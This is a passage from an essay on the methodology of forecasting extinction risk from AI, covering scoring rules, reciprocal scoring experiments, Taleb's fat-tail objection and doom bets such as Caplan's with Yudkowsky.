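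A forecaster can also derive the number from a theory, as is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the AI.

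That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a chance too small to see on the organisers' graph. Kapoor and Narayanan read the participants' reasons and found mostly ordinary speculation. For example, participants suggested that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to help its computers run, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

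A precise number can have a very casual origin. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, once put the chance of AI doom at 2%. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes about the "rigorous Bayesian methodology" behind it. He took the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

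The ordinary average would have been 25%. That forecast would also give him the best expected Brier score if he thought each group equally likely to be right.

Aaronson also doubts that people know what should count as AI doom. His 2% was for a superintelligence that kills everyone while pursuing some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. He gives a much higher probability to a catastrophe that involves AI in some way, because he expects nearly everything to involve AI. If a president started a nuclear war on the advice of an AI program, even a referee who survived might not know how to score the forecast.

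A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay raised a related difficulty. We can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit the earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but we can't leave human action out of a forecast about AI, because people build AI. It is also unrealistic to assume that developers would ignore safety, since a product has to do what its users want. So when an expert puts the risk of extinction at 3%, it is unclear whether the figure already allows for the precautions that people want it to justify.

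### How little exaggeration costs

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%. The expected cost of misstating a probability is the square of the error:

(0.01 − 0.0001)² = 0.000098

The table compares this with two other mistakes.

| True chance | Stated chance | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, logarithmic score |
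| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.000098 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Under the Brier score, overstating the probability of a rare disaster a hundredfold carries about a hundredth of the penalty for being ten percentage points wrong about a coin toss. The logarithmic score penalizes understating a small risk much more than overstating one.

In the essay's thought experiment, forecaster F always knows the true probability. G knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that G's exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

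This is too strong. F and G answer different questions in the calculation, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If both answer the same questions, they tie whenever the true chance is 1% or more, and most of the luck cancels out. Telling them apart by Brier score then takes roughly 100,000 questions, or only about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%. We can also check calibration directly. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

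We could identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare events in general by asking them hundreds of questions about floods, coups and accidents. But a forecaster can be accurate about those events and still exaggerate the danger from AI. The objection about scores therefore depends on the lack of comparable cases, which is the stronger argument.

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the published estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. If election forecasters favoured incumbents, a few elections would expose the bias, but no series of outcomes can correct the extinction estimates. Kapoor and Narayanan would still trust forecasting experts over AI experts, because trained forecasters have usually done better than specialists. But on the AI questions from the 2022 tournament that have since resolved,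 the specialists did better.

### The size of the loss

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a different objection to scoring forecasts as yes or no. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, because the market will probably go up but the average result is a loss of 2.3%.

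The problem is worst for what statisticians call fat-tailed losses, where a few enormous events account for much of the total. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than K falls in proportion to K^−α, where α measures how quickly large losses become rare. The average size of the losses above K is then

K × α / (α − 1)

If α is 2, this is twice the threshold, and if α is 1.15, it is nearly eight times the threshold. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite answer. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) put α for pandemics and wars well below 1. Someone could therefore be exactly right about the chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people and still have little idea how many deaths to expect.

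This objection applies less to extinction than to most disasters, because extinction is a yes-or-no event and everyone dies if it happens. It matters more for the tournaments' other category, catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, because one that killed 11% would count the same as one that killed 90%.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that they never meant superforecasting to measure extreme losses. Taleb wants society to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer threats, and they argue that this is compatible with their own aim of fewer false alarms for any given share of threats caught. They illustrate this with rough figures based on earlier tournaments. To catch half of all real threats, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms on 31% of harmless cases, and superforecasters on 16%. Catching 84% of real threats would raise those rates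 to 67% and 50%.

They also concede that their methods probably help less and less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where the benefit ends.

Taleb and his co-authors rejected the compromise. They insist that skill at predicting whether a threshold will be crossed gives no information about how large the losses will be if it is. Both sides cite *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, a 2013 paper by Taleb and Tetlock. Tetlock says it recognised that the approaches were complementary, and Taleb says it claimed the exact opposite.

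Tetlock seems right that a government can improve its forecasts and prepare for extremes at the same time. But this doesn't show that superforecasters can judge the risk of extinction. Taleb's preferred tool, extreme value theory, wouldn't give us a better estimate either. It uses the pattern of large events to estimate how often very large ones occur, and there is no series of AI disasters to apply it to.

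### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' long-range answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had already tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. They learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest answers. If forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, they can best match them by doing the same.

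Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Serious research would lead them to 500 million, a quick search to 100 million, and no work to zero. They win if they all say 500 million, but also if they all say zero. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, their best strategy is to do it too.

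But this works only if they expect research to lead everyone to the same answer. In the 2022 tournament, research did not lead everyone to agree about extinction from AI.

In their first experiment, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, such as the oil price and the number of Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three groups and added 17 superforecasters. The table gives the median error of each group on a scale where zero is the control group's average and lower is better.

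| Group | How to win a prize | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | be accurate | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | match a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | be accurate | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel's forecasts made best guesses as accurate as those of people who tried to predict the outcome, though their ranges were slightly worse. This is encouraging, but the questions resolved within four weeks and forecasters could look up plenty of evidence. The reciprocal group was also trying to match superforecasters who were competing on accuracy, whereas two teams predicting each other's forecasts for 2100 are aiming only at each other's guesses.

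The second experiment was more like that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from Covid, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They were much less successful at predicting the number of deaths, which shows that skilled teams can agree closely and still be badly wrong. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had already reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters also thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for this, although the orders in those studies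 were often less strict.

Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their true beliefs. The average difference was only about 15%, but a scoring rule is supposed to remove any reason to misreport.

The incentive could be stronger for forecasts of extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the 2022 medians are now public, so people in a future tournament could start from those. Their forecasts would move closer together without anyone learning anything about AI.

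Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore knowledge they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But large teams don't help when most people have heard an argument and rejected it. If a minority is right about rapid capability gain, reciprocal scoring rewards its members for predicting the majority's mistaken forecast.

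### Better questions and explanations

In 2022 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock built a larger programme around reciprocal scoring. They acknowledge in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", so they also want to reward good questions, explanations and policies.

They would judge a question by dividing the difference its answer would make to the average forecast of the disaster by how much forecasters would still disagree. Suppose forecasters would put the risk at 8% on average if some warning sign appeared and at 2% if it didn't, and that their estimates would typically vary by 3 points in either case. The question's score would be 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The ratio leaves out the probability of the warning sign, so a question about an almost impossible event could score well. The later study of conditional trees used a measure that accounts for this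 probability.

The programme applies a stricter test to explanations. A team earns credit if its explanation makes the other team's forecasts more accurate. For example, if the other team raises its forecast from 30% to 60% and the event happens, its Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.16, and the explaining team earns the difference, 0.33. If the event doesn't happen, the explaining team loses credit. This is the best idea in the programme because credit depends on real outcomes. But it can test only explanations of events whose outcomes will be known soon, and someone who explains next year's chip sales well may still be wrong about extinction.

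Each team would estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk if a government adopted it immediately. The estimates assume immediate adoption because governments often act only when things are already bad. A carbon tax might look useless, for example, if politicians were likely to pass it only after Florida had flooded. Comparing the same world with and without the policy also partly answers the reader who asked which precautions a forecast includes. But nobody can check the estimates, because we see only one of the two worlds.

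Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate the possible benefit of their methods by imagining a 10% risk of extinction from biological threats. Ordinary expert advice would reduce the risk to 8%, and their methods would reduce it to 5.7%. They call these figures guesswork. Even if the methods worked, survivors couldn't tell whether the risk they had faced was 8% or 5.7%.

They also argue that governments don't always need long-range forecasts. If a government can adjust its policy as new evidence arrives, forecasts one to five years ahead may be enough. This is plausible for a danger that grows slowly, but rapid capability gain is a harder case because a government might have only weeks or months to adjust.

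### Betting on the end of the world

People sometimes test a belief by asking the person who holds it to bet on it. Taleb credits the mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the idea that a belief is equivalent to a price. If you give an event a 10% chance, you should be equally willing to buy or sell, for ten cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it happens. But a bet on human extinction is worthless to the buyer even if it wins, since nobody would be left to pay or spend the money. Its price would be close to zero however frightened people were.

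Econlib (2012) describes a way round this, in which the doubter pays first and the person predicting doom repays a larger sum if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Under the main rule in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the earth.

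Yudkowsky receives $100 in 2017 and repays $200 in 2030 if humanity survives. If he values money equally in both years, he should accept only if he gives doom at least a 50% chance. If he discounts future money at 3% a year, the threshold falls to about 27%, and at 5% it falls to about 6%.

*Doom loans* points out that a bet like this is a loan. Doubling the money over ten years is the same as charging 7.18% interest a year. Over the thirteen years of Caplan's bet, the rate is about 5.5% above inflation. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank would do better to do so, because the bank can't collect after human extinction either. The doubter risks not being repaid, since the pessimist has good reason to spend the money now.

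In a larger bet, a sceptic paid €10,000 to Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it came. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* gives the sceptic's estimate of extinction risk as one in ten million a year. The bet runs to the end of 2027. Their estimates were so far apart that almost any terms would have looked attractive to both, so the bet doesn't help us decide which probability between them is right. The result won't help much either, because even if Colbourn's view implied a 45% chance of extinction by the deadline, survival would favour the sceptic's view by only 1.8 to one.

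The bets do show that people are serious. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn says that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact and that he has offered to bet up to $250,000, selling a rental house if necessary.

### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

Kapoor and Narayanan advise governments to adopt policies that do some good even if existential risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase that risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

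Tetlock and his co-authors go further and argue that nobody can set priorities without at least a tacit estimate. In the earlier example, a safety programme is worth having if the risk of catastrophe is above one in four million, so a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower. An official who calls the risk unknowable may still make that decision, but others cannot examine the assumption behind it.

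A decision doesn't always reveal a probability, though. The government might reject the programme because it thinks the programme wouldn't work or would be unjust. Even when a decision does depend on the risk, it shows only whether the official believes the risk is above or below a threshold.

A guess can still be inaccurate when it is written as a number, and the number can mislead people just as the word "possible" does. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

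They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable when deciding whether a state may limit people's freedom, but it's a poor guide to what will happen. In 2009 Aaronson told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI could plausibly be thousands of years away. Aaronson thought he was admitting ignorance, but he now says his mistake was to demand proof only from people who expected a dramatic change. He warns against using ignorance as an excuse to assume things will stay roughly the same.

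For many decisions, a threshold is more useful than a precise forecast. The 2022 tournament couldn't settle whether the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38% or 3%, but both figures are far above the threshold of one in four million. To reject the programme because the risk is too small, the government would have to believe that the superforecasters had overestimated it by a factor of more than 15,000. Kapoor and Narayanan think the forecasts may be vast overestimates, and no forecaster's record can rule that out. But a government that rejected the programme for this reason would have to defend a specific claim, and its critics could ask for the evidence.
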